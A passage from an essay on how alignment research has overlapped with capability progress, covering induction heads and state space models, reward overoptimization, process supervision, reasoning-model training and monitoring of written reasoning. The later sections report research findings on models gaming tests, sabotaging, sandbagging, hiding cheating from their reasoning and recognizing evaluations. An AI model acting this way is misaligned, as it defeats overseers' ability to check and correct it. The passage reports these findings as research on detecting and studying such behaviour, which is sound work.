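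Fu and colleagues then trained language models with about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text. They reported perplexity, a measure of prediction error. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Layer | Induction head task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
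| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention (ordinary transformer) | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

H3 narrowed the gap with the transformer from 3.4 points to 0.4. People took more notice of the H3 hybrid, which beat the transformer by one point. But the older Gated State Spaces layer also beat the transformer when combined with two attention layers, and came within 0.2 points of the H3 hybrid. The design inspired by interpretability therefore made a large difference in a model without attention but very little in the hybrids, which performed best.

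The hybrid also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer of similar size. With the longest prompts tested, it produced 1,240 tokens per second and the transformer produced 520. The speed comes from the running summary, which state space models had before anyone studied induction heads.

### What later architectures kept

Gu and Dao (2023) made the next big improvement with *Mamba*. Dao had co-led the H3 work. They merged H3's block with another standard component and again used induction heads as a motivation and a test. A Mamba layer trained on sequences of 256 tokens solved the induction task perfectly on sequences of about a million tokens, while no other method they tried worked on sequences more than twice its training length.

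Mamba's main novelty, though, was to make the rules for updating the summary depend on the current token. In H3 the rules are the same for every token. Gu and Dao's change lets the model store information from some tokens and ignore others, much as older recurrent networks did with their gates. On a task that requires copying some tokens while skipping others, H3 scored 57.0%. With the new rules inside H3's block the score was 99.7%, and without that block it was 97.0%. On a set of standard language tests, a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 63.3%, against 58.0% for the H3 hybrid of about that size and 61.7% for a transformer with 6.9 billion.

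One part of H3, the shift, did survive for years as a "short convolution" that mixes each token with the few before it. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) found that Mamba fails to learn associative recall without it. Two successors, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, also contain short convolutions, and *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (2026) found that removing them makes predictions worse. However, Gu and Dao described H3's version as a standard local convolution under another name, so others might well have added one without help from interpretability. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, March 2026) showed that the short convolution can be replaced by a new update rule, which also mixes in the previous token.

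These layers are now in large models. According to Lahoti and colleagues, hybrids that combine Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet with attention match pure transformers and are much more efficient. *SpectralShift* (2026) lists MiniMax-01, Nemotron-H, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear among recent models that use layers of this general family. Interpretability had a real but small influence on these layers, which also draw on linear attention, the gates of older networks and a recall test from 2016. If Anthropic had never published, the designers of H3 would have lost their most revealing test, on which one older layer scored barely above chance. They would still have had associative recall, on which the same layers also fell short. So *b*, the time by which the work brought capabilities forward, is probably months at most for this one type of architecture.

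Other model designers have used the same finding. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) proposed a change to attention and justified it partly with a proof that the change lets a transformer form induction heads with fewer and narrower layers.

### The dispute over publishing

H3 worried some safety researchers and was one reason Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* in April 2023. They described three ways interpretability could speed up capabilities: an attempt to make a network easier to understand might also make it better, a finding might give someone else an idea, or the tools might help engineers debug their models faster. They knew of no examples of the first and two of the second, H3 and a follow-up called Hyena, whose developers confirmed that induction heads had been a core motivation.

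Hobbhahn and Chan did not find it very reassuring that there were only two cases in several years. They suspected that interpretability had done little for capabilities because it was not yet good enough to do much for anything, and that its usefulness for alignment and for capabilities would grow together. They also expected a few findings to account for most of the effect, so a run of harmless papers would be weak evidence that the next one would be harmless. They recommended "differential publishing", in which researchers first show work with high capability potential to a few trusted people and publish the rest widely. By this standard, a method for detecting a concept inside a model is fairly safe to publish widely, but researchers should first show a basic insight into how networks work to a few trusted people.

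Soares had made a related argument that spring in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He supported the field and thought it was still far from insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected it to reach such insights before it could make advanced AI safe, and wanted researchers to stop publishing by then. He preferred a network of people in different organizations who share freely with each other and promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. He added that people who want secrecy should worry much more about open capability research.

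The commenter 1a3orn replied that this treats interpretability as a hunt for one big insight, and that secrecy does much more harm if progress comes instead from tools that thousands of people use and improve, as with cars or programming libraries. 1a3orn would rather have capabilities six months further along, with everyone able to look inside their models easily, than have neither the speed-up nor the tools. In the terms used earlier, this accepts a *b* of six months in return for a larger *a*, the time safety gains.

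Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, also opposed secrecy. He thought it would stunt a young field, and that choosing good projects matters more than deciding afterwards whether to publish them. Stephen Casper pointed out that most methods for making networks more interpretable make them perform worse. Another respondent thought real alignment would require understanding a language model well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training. This respondent added that anyone who understood that much could probably also build much better models.

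Both sides pointed out that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability. In the comments under the post, one reader argued that publishing therefore helps safety in relative terms, since a new result adds a lot to a small field and hardly anything to a huge one. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a later forum post about H3, concluded the opposite, arguing that when a result has both uses, the larger group will exploit it first. Both effects can be real, and which is larger depends on how useful the result is to people who build models. The first argument seems right for a catalogue of what the neurons in one network respond to, while a simple task that predicts which architectures will be good at language is closer to the second.

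The rules proposed in 2023 would have been hard to apply to induction heads in advance. Anthropic's paper described a circuit in existing models and did not explain how to build better ones. Soares's rule would almost certainly have allowed its publication. Differential publishing might have held it back as a basic insight, but would also have held back much of the field's best work. The episode fits Soares's concern in 2018 that alignment theory might be like probability theory.

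Predictions about H3 itself have proved less accurate. According to the case study, this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art, and Chan replied that, as far as he knew, no advance credited to interpretability had reached the leading models or lasted as models grew. Architectures related to H3 have since been used in large commercial models, though mostly alongside attention and with a different central mechanism. That took about three years to become clear, which makes it hard to learn quickly from such cases.

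### Audits before release

As of 2023, interpretability had also produced few new alignment methods. One commenter on the case study could name only one, steering a model by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity, and others suggested two more. Early demonstrations that language models can deceive people came mostly from prompting the models and watching what they did.

Auditing has since become a practical use of interpretability. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, played a version of the auditing game with a language model. They trained it to exploit known flaws in reward models, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, without access to its internals or training data. The result is encouraging, but the successful teams also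 searched the training data and provoked revealing answers, so it does not show that interpretability was necessary.

That autumn, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour before releasing it. The model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would act elsewhere. Anthropic's interpretability team found internal patterns connected with this suspicion, suppressed them and ran tests again, and in some of them the model behaved worse. This method tested whether the suspicion contributed to the model's good behaviour more directly than reading its answers could.

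Nanda cited this work as an influence in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, where he explained why his team had moved away from trying to understand networks completely. The team now chooses problems where it can measure success in today's models. This makes a safety benefit easier to demonstrate. It may also make the work more useful to other engineers, since a tool that reliably finds the cause of one kind of model failure can often find the cause of another.

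### Uses in training

Researchers have also used internal features to influence training. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and their colleagues found patterns of activity that correspond to traits such as flattery or making things up. They then trained two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on data that would normally instil these traits. The researchers added the pattern for a trait during training so that the model didn't have to learn it. When they removed the pattern afterwards, the trait was weaker. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly fell. This is a safety gain with a low alignment tax and no obvious capability side effect, though the models were small.

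In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training often fails to carry over to new situations, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* is more optimistic. If Lindsey is right, good behaviour in the contexts developers tested may not extend to others, so developers of large models need to know what a round of training changed inside the model.

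On the capability side, the linguist Christopher Potts argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that years of studying attention have led to many fundamental improvements. His examples include attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention but contribute little meaning. He counts informal analysis by engineers as interpretability, even when it looks nothing like the field's usual methods. By that definition, interpretability has contributed a lot to capabilities, but most of those contributions come from people who were already trying to improve models. They are therefore poor evidence about the side effects of safety research.

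So far, little public evidence supports the bigger fears of 2023. Hobbhahn and Chan worried that understanding superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, might cut the computation transformers need by a factor of ten. They considered a method that only lists those features less risky. Researchers have mostly taken that approach, using sparse autoencoders, which are small extra networks that re-express a model's activity as a short list of active features. Hobbhahn and Chan also feared that developers would train models against the tools for detecting deception until the tools stopped working. Developers create a related danger when they penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. AI companies may know more than they publish about either risk.

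### Mapping a model that already exists

Interpretability usually comes after the capability it explains. People noticed in-context learning in GPT-2 in 2019 and used it heavily in GPT-3 in 2020, but Olsson and colleagues didn't publish their explanation until 2022. Some of this delay is unavoidable, because researchers can't map a network's features until it has been trained. The delay matters less for auditing, which has to be done by the time the model is released. The first auditing games were on image classifiers in about 2019, so the idea was about six years old when Anthropic audited Sonnet 4.5.

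Some of the work carries over from one model to the next. A sparse autoencoder fits only the model it was trained on, but researchers can train another for the next model. They are still improving the method, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a preliminary variant that averages over whole turns of a conversation. Findings can carry over too. Anthropic first described induction heads in two-layer transformers, and the 2025 experiment found them doing the same job in much larger models from another company, Alibaba's Qwen series.

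Interpretability findings carry over less easily to a new architecture. The 2025 comparison of transformers with state space models found that attention and Mamba both do very well at associative recall but use different mechanisms. As developers replace attention layers with relatives of Mamba, researchers will have to redo part of the analysis of transformer mechanisms that helped inspire H3.

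## Reward models and the training of reasoning models, 2021–2026

In RLHF, any mistake in the reward model becomes part of what the model is trained to do, and it matters more the harder developers train. Alignment researchers studied this problem because they expected strong optimization of a slightly wrong goal to be dangerous. Capability researchers wanted a reward they could train on for thousands of steps without making the model worse. From 2024, this kind of training produced reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They are probably the most important advance since ChatGPT, so it matters whether alignment research contributed to them.

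### When a higher score means a worse answer

Stiennon and colleagues noticed in 2020 that people liked a model's summaries less once it had trained too hard against the reward model. Measuring this decline properly would have taken a huge number of human ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a large reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated its score as the true quality of an answer and called it the gold score. They used the large model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, fitted smaller reward models to most of these comparisons, then optimized language models against the smaller ones.

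The smaller models' scores kept climbing. The gold score climbed at first, levelled off and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, the gold score for picking the best of *n* answers followed

gold score = d(α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n,

and for reinforcement learning it followed

gold score = d(α − β log d).

Here α describes how much a little optimization helps, and β (unrelated to the drift penalty of the same name) describes how quickly the reward model's errors catch up. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the best of *n* answers gives:

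| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The answer a reward model rates highest out of 60,000 is worse than the one it rates highest out of 16, because so large a set includes answers the model badly overrates. Gao and colleagues derived a formula for this effect from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

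Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. The drift penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance from the original model, so it worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings. Their gold model was also a network fitted to people's rankings, and it may have made some of the same errors as the smaller ones. If so, people would notice the decline before the gold score showed it.

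*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall, fitting the same formula, in newer methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the 2022 study as its closest predecessor and notes that the earlier study did not find a clean law for the amount of preference data.

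Gao and colleagues hoped their measurements would help avoid dangerous misalignment. But an engineer with no interest in safety also wants to know where the peak is, because the product is best there.

### Grading the steps

In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a "verifier" to predict whether a written solution to a school maths problem was correct. The language model wrote many solutions and the verifier picked one. The verifier learned only from whether each final answer was right, an approach called outcome supervision. This approach can reward a faulty method that happens to produce the right answer. For example, someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct.

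Process supervision grades each step of a solution, so a wrong step counts as a mistake even if the final answer is right. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a nonprofit, argued for it on safety grounds in April 2022. That November, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, including Geoffrey Irving, compared it on school maths with outcome supervision, which grades only the final answer. Both methods got about the same share of final answers right, though outcome supervision needed less labelling.

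*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a version of GPT-4, harder problems and far more human labels. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as good, bad or neutral, stopping at the first mistake in each solution. Most of the solutions they saw had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model, so each contained an error that the model had missed. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made each label about as useful as 2.6 labels collected without this selection.

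The reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. If it gave three steps 0.98, 0.95 and 0.10, the solution scored about 0.09, and the third step's low score showed where to look for the mistake.

| Method of choosing among many solutions | Competition maths | New exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
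| Most common answer | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| Outcome-supervised reward model | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Process-supervised reward model | 78.2% | 72.9% |

The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so this comparison is a little unfair. Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, using their best reward model instead of human graders, and process supervision still did clearly better.

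They also called process supervision "inherently safer", because it rewards reasoning that people endorse and does not treat a good outcome as proof of good behaviour. Since it also gave more accurate results, they said it had a negative alignment tax and hoped developers would adopt it for that reason. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) listed process supervision among cheap ways to make models more capable, citing the same result, a gain of about 8%.

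Lightman and colleagues gave good evidence that step-by-step grading improves accuracy, but they did not test safety. They used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. A model trained against step-by-step grades might learn to reason as people would like, but it might also learn to write steps that fool the grader, since the grader is a learned reward model like those Gao and colleagues had studied.

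### Rewards that a program can check

A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the model's final answer to a maths problem against the known answer, or runs the model's code on a set of tests, and awards 1 or 0. The reward doesn't depend on a learned prediction, so optimization can't exploit errors in one.

OpenAI previewed the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but published little about its training. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started with a model that had only learned to predict text and gave it maths, coding and logic questions, with an instruction to reason before answering. The reward depended on whether the answer was right and whether the reasoning and answer were in the required format.

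For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compared each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

Suppose four of 16 attempts are right and score 1, and the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method, like RLHF, needs a model that sometimes succeeds.

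During training, the share of problems from a US school competition that DeepSeek's R1-Zero model solved on its first try rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became more common as it went back over its own work, although nobody had shown it examples of doing so. DeepSeek used what it learned from R1-Zero to build R1, a more polished model.

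Much of the machinery came from RLHF:

| Part of the training | InstructGPT | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A model that imitates answers people wrote | A model that only predicts text |
| Source of the reward | A reward model fitted to human rankings | An automatic check |
| How the model learns | PPO | GRPO, which keeps PPO's limit on the size of each update |
| What each answer competes with | A second network's estimate | The average of 16 attempts |
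| Drift penalty | Against the starting model | Small, and against a copy that DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps |

Replacing the copy let the model move far from its starting point over 10,400 steps. The 2022 curves show that this would have been reckless with a learned reward model.

DeepSeek tried step-by-step reward models early in the project and gave up on them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several well-known projects developed, DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also wrote that a learned step grader "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs resource-intensive retraining. The company had already tested step-by-step grading in its 2024 paper introducing GRPO and found it slightly better than grading outcomes.

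A later theoretical result makes the choice of outcome rewards look less surprising. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proved that, under standard assumptions, learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from steps, where the polynomial depends on the number of steps. That can still be a lot more data in practice, but the proof removes the main theoretical reason to think outcome rewards could not work for long reasoning.

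### Did alignment research lead to reasoning models?

DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on maths without process supervision, which grades each step of a model's reasoning. Lightman, Kosaraju, Cobbe and Sutskever all worked on *Let's Verify Step by Step*, OpenAI's study of process supervision, and OpenAI later listed all four among o1's foundational contributors. They had spent a year studying how models reason in steps, but OpenAI has not said whether it used process supervision to train o1.

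Verifiable rewards have a separate history, which includes two projects from outside alignment research. In 2017, Victor Zhong and colleagues at Salesforce used reinforcement learning to train a model to turn questions into database queries, with a reward based on what the query returned. In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a language model write out its reasoning and trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer.

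There is a stronger case that RLHF contributed to reasoning models. By 2024 the large AI companies had engineers and software for running reinforcement learning on language models, largely because chatbots required them. GRPO is a replacement for PPO in this kind of training that needs less compute. DeepSeek noted that the web pages in its training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so even R1-Zero may have learned something indirectly from models trained on human ratings.

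However, PPO came from general research on reinforcement learning, and verifiable rewards are simpler to use than human feedback. Without RLHF, researchers would have had to build the tools to train reasoning models once language models could solve some hard problems. That could have delayed reasoning models by some months, perhaps more if chatbots had also arrived later and attracted less money. For process supervision, the capability speed-up *b* looks close to zero outside OpenAI. The safety gain *a* also looks small, because no developer is known to have trained a leading model with process supervision.

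### Learned graders return

Automatic checks cover only some tasks. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because it could not easily check them, and no program can check whether a story is good. *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's methods, noted that a model can get full marks for a right answer reached through flawed reasoning, although a proof with flawed reasoning is useless. It called for reliable step-by-step rewards that resist reward hacking.

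DeepSeek went back to learned reward models at the end of R1's training. One, trained on 66,000 comparisons made by another DeepSeek model, predicted which answers users would find more helpful, and the other judged safety. DeepSeek used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. In a test of longer training, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming, much as Gao and colleagues would have predicted. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, suggests that the learned rewards were safe to add only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust.

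The final stage of R1's training, which also continued the training on reasoning, raised its score on one test of user preferences from 75.6 to 92.3, but its score on competition maths only from 78.1 to 79.8. Customers care about both, so developers had a commercial reason to build learned graders that would remain reliable through more training.

One approach is to score answers with a rubric, a list of separate things to check. In 2025 Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, trained models on medical and science questions with a rubric written for each question. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for plain language. An answer that advises emergency care in plain language but doesn't ask about other symptoms earns 7 of 10 points, or a reward of 0.7. On a medical benchmark, training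 with rubrics worked up to about 30% better than training with a single overall mark from a model.

In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used self-critique to train Kimi K2, one of the strongest open models of the time. K2 compared its own answers using written rubrics, and its developers kept improving its judgment using tasks with verifiable rewards. Some rubrics were included only to prevent reward hacking. One banned opening an answer with a compliment to the user. The developers acknowledged that their rules might favour answers that sound confident even when the question is unclear.

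In November 2025 DeepSeek returned to the problem it had set aside and published DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes proofs. It is trained using a second model, which lists each proof's flaws in words and marks the proof as a whole, so DeepSeek did not have to define a step. At first this grader could earn full credit for a correct mark even if it had invented the flaws, so DeepSeek trained a third model to check whether the flaws were real. The prover also had to assess its own proofs honestly. DeepSeekMath-V2 reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

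These methods closely resemble earlier alignment research. Constitutional AI used written principles and a model as judge in 2022, and CriticGPT listed flaws in code in 2024. Grading the grader is a small version of the recursive plan from 2018. Its influence is hard to measure, because asking one model to mark another's work is an obvious idea once models can do it. Still, researchers had proposed these methods to supervise systems that people could not judge, and by 2025 others were using them to make such systems more capable.

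### Models that exploit the check

An automatic check is harder to fool than a learned reward model, but it measures only what it tests. A program can pass its tests without working, either by recognizing the test inputs and printing the expected outputs or by interfering with the testing software. A chatbot that hacks its reward becomes flattering or long-winded, while an agent may change files on a real computer and report success.

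OpenAI's March 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* describes cases like this, found while training a reasoning model on programming tasks. One trick was to make the test program exit before running the tests, and the model came to use it on many of the training tasks.

The effects can go beyond programming. Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic taught a model about reward hacks and then trained it in coding environments that the company used for its products. The model learned to hack them, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users in tests, reason about harmful goals and attempt sabotage, including in the code for the research project itself. Ordinary RLHF made it behave well in chat but not reliably as an agent. Training that stopped the hacking, or that covered more varied situations, worked better. A 2026 replication with open models produced the hacking every time but the wider misbehaviour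 only sometimes, so the link is real but may depend on the model and the training.

Reasoning training therefore made a problem from 2016 more urgent for alignment researchers. Agents that learn to finish tasks by any available means are also more worrying once they have wide access to computers. In the incidents of 2026, models with such access broke into outside companies' systems while being tested.

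### Reading what a model writes to itself

The same training also produced written reasoning that is useful to overseers. In August 2022, Tamera Lanham had proposed getting language models to reason in words so that people could check the reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Reasoning models write out their reasoning because it makes them better at hard problems.

In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI tested how much reading a reasoning model's chain of thought helps a second model detect reward hacking. The monitor caught far more reward hacking by models such as o3-mini when it could read their reasoning than when it saw only their actions and outputs, because the reasoning often included an explicit plan to cheat. GPT-4o could serve as the monitor even though it was weaker than the model it monitored, which is encouraging for scalable oversight.

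A model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) tested models on pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both, with a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini did this in 13% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 0.37% and a reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 0.04%. The reasoning models did well, but the test covers simple factual questions, on which a model has little incentive to misstate its reasoning.

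Developers may have to give up some performance to keep a model's reasoning readable. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language. In an experiment on a smaller model, this reward slightly lowered coding scores. That is a small alignment tax, although DeepSeek accepted it to please users.

OpenAI tried penalizing a model whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating. A little of this training made the model both more capable and better behaved. With more of it, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

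Google later ran into the same problem by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took but did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

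In a similar run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so penalizing the reasoning probably caused the change in the other run. Two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model, but it was in the same direction as in OpenAI's experiment. Dragan and Popa gave the accident as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

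Models may also become harder to monitor even without any such penalty. OpenAI has reported growth in what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it might be graded or overseen, and warned that this reasoning may not stay visible in what the model writes. Cheng pointed out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling the content of its reasoning when asked to, and that nobody knew this at its release because no benchmark for it existed yet.

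### Reasoning about safety rules

Reasoning models can also reason about how they should behave. In December 2024 OpenAI published deliberative alignment, a method it had used on o1. Developers give a reasoning model a request and the relevant part of OpenAI's written safety policy. The model reasons about how the policy applies and then answers. Another model, also given the policy, grades the results, and the developers keep the best ones. They then remove the policy from the prompts and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without it, so that it learns to recall the rules.

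OpenAI then trained the model with reinforcement learning, again using a grader that had access to the policy. In this stage, OpenAI gave the grader only the model's final answer, not its reasoning, to avoid teaching the model to write deceptive reasoning. Google's accident later illustrated this risk.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user disguises a harmful request with a simple cipher. The model decodes it, recalls the relevant rule and refuses. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted attempts to get around its rules better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests, so the method reduced the alignment tax. Constitutional AI had not taught a model to consult its principles while answering.

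OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, later used the method against covert misbehaviour, such as secretly withholding information or deliberately underperforming. In their tests, it cut the rate of such behaviour in the model o3 from 13% to 0.4%. Part of the drop may be because the trained model more often recognized that it was being tested. In another model, o4-mini, the effect weakened after further capability training. The model then deliberately underperformed in 14 of 600 samples of one test, up from none, and did not mention the safety rules in any of the 14.

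Deliberative alignment would have been of little use before models could reason well, but better reasoning also makes failures of a model's safeguards worse. DeepSeek's researchers warned that once someone gets past R1's safeguards, its better reasoning makes the dangerous plans it produces easier to carry out.

### Which came first

| Technique | Proposed | First shown to work | First used in a leading model |
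|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable rewards for language | By 2017 | 2017, on database queries | September 2024, probably OpenAI o1 |
| Process supervision | By April 2022 | November 2022, on school maths | None confirmed |
| Predicting over-optimization | October 2022 | October 2022 | Not known |
| Written principles and self-critique as rewards | December 2022, for harmlessness | 2025, for general ability | July 2025, Kimi K2 |
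| Monitoring written reasoning | August 2022 | March 2025 | By March 2025, at OpenAI |
| Deliberative alignment | Published December 2024 | Published December 2024 | 2024, OpenAI o1 |

Three of the alignment ideas were ready about two years before reasoning models: process supervision, the over-optimization curves and the proposal to monitor written reasoning. That is a better record than that of critics and debate. But developers, who would have adopted process supervision for its accuracy, used a simpler method instead. Monitoring became practical because capability researchers happened to choose a method that makes models reason in words.

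They may not keep to that choice, because long written reasoning is slow and uses a lot of computation. The survey of DeepSeek's methods describes research on models that reason in internal numbers instead, which uses less. The survey suggests translating the numbers into words when a user wants to inspect the reasoning, but overseers would then have to trust that the translation is accurate.

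## Attempts to define and measure the overlap, 2022–2026

The side effects of RLHF and of the work on induction heads became clear only after other people had used the results, but someone choosing a project needs a way to predict such effects beforehand. From 2022, several researchers proposed tests for this, while others argued that the distinction between alignment and capability research was too confused for any such test to work.

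### The norm of minimal side effects

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed that safety research should improve the balance between safety and general capability, and that the most cautious researchers should try to avoid any capability side effects. By general capability they meant qualities such as accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. Because greater capability can help or harm safety, a project that raises both safety scores and capability may not reduce total risk.

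To apply the norm, a researcher measures how a method changes both a safety score and the results of standard capability tests, such as ImageNet, which measures how well a model recognizes objects in photographs. Suppose a method raises a model's score for detecting unfamiliar inputs from 70 to 80. If the model's ImageNet accuracy stays at 76%, the method meets the norm. If accuracy rises to 82%, and other models with 82% accuracy already score 80 on detection, the method has improved safety only as much as ordinary progress would have.

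Their main example of an area that passes was anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike those seen in training. More accurate classifiers are usually better at it, but some methods improve detection while leaving accuracy almost unchanged. Better classifiers alone would not be enough, because extending the trend to perfect ImageNet accuracy gives a detection score of only about 88, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect detection scores 100.

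Learning from people's preferences fails the test, because people prefer smarter models. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested teaching models about lasting human values, such as knowledge and friendship, rather than which summary or program a user likes better. Truthfulness partly fails, because it includes accuracy, which is a capability. They recommended working on its other two components, calibration (being right 70% of the time when 70% sure) and honesty (asserting only what the model believes).

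Whether an alignment technique also counts as a capability advance can depend on which tests a researcher picks. RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on reading comprehension and translation, so a researcher who ran only the usual academic tests in 2022 would have found no capability gain. But RLHF also made the model far more useful to customers, and it was used in ChatGPT. Hendrycks counts following instructions and being helpful as general capabilities, so by his criteria InstructGPT was a capability advance.

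### Christiano's objection

Soon after ChatGPT's release, Christiano and Hendrycks argued about the norm in a forum thread. Christiano thought that avoiding all safety work with side effects would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays. He preferred to estimate something like

value of a project = safety progress − X × acceleration of capabilities,

where X is the amount of safety progress needed to make up for one unit of acceleration. He would choose ten units of safety with one of capability over one unit of safety with none. By this formula he is right unless X is greater than 9.

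Hendrycks agreed that the balance is what ultimately matters, but he expected people to estimate it badly when competition is strong and the rewards for making models more capable are large. He wanted a rule that a growing field could check by measurement.

They also disagreed about what counts as a capability. Christiano pointed out that companies hold products back because models are unreliable or confidently say false things, so any work on robustness or honesty that succeeds in practice will make AI more valuable. Hendrycks replied that commercial value is different from general capability and has a much smaller effect on how soon dangerous AI arrives. He thought worrying about commercial value would rule out nearly all useful safety work, including public discussion of the risks. Yet in the same thread he blamed InstructGPT for bringing ChatGPT forward and drawing billions of dollars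 into AI. That harm came through commercial value, so it is hard to see how the norm can ignore commercial value.

Christiano was not worried, mainly because of the size of the field. He guessed that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety without caring about side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Even another 10% of researchers working directly on capabilities might add only 3%, because researchers get in one another's way and progress depends heavily on computing power.

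A comment on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a forum post from 2023, gives a formula for comparing the harm with the benefit:

harm from side effects / benefit to safety = A × B × C.

A is the share of AI researchers who work on safety. B is how much a safety researcher speeds up capabilities, relative to a capabilities researcher. C is how bad a month of faster capability progress is, relative to how good a month of faster safety progress is. If A and B are both 10% and C is 10, side effects cancel a tenth of the benefit of safety research. If A is instead 1%, they cancel a hundredth. The commenter settled on a loss of about 1%, partly because better chips and experience with products also drive AI progress. Ruling out 30% of safety topics would reduce the benefit by far more than that, because everyone would crowd into the remaining topics.

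The commenter thought other safety researchers disagreed mostly about B. B is 1 if safety researchers speed up capabilities as much as capability researchers do. In that case, with A = 10%, the harm is as large as the benefit.

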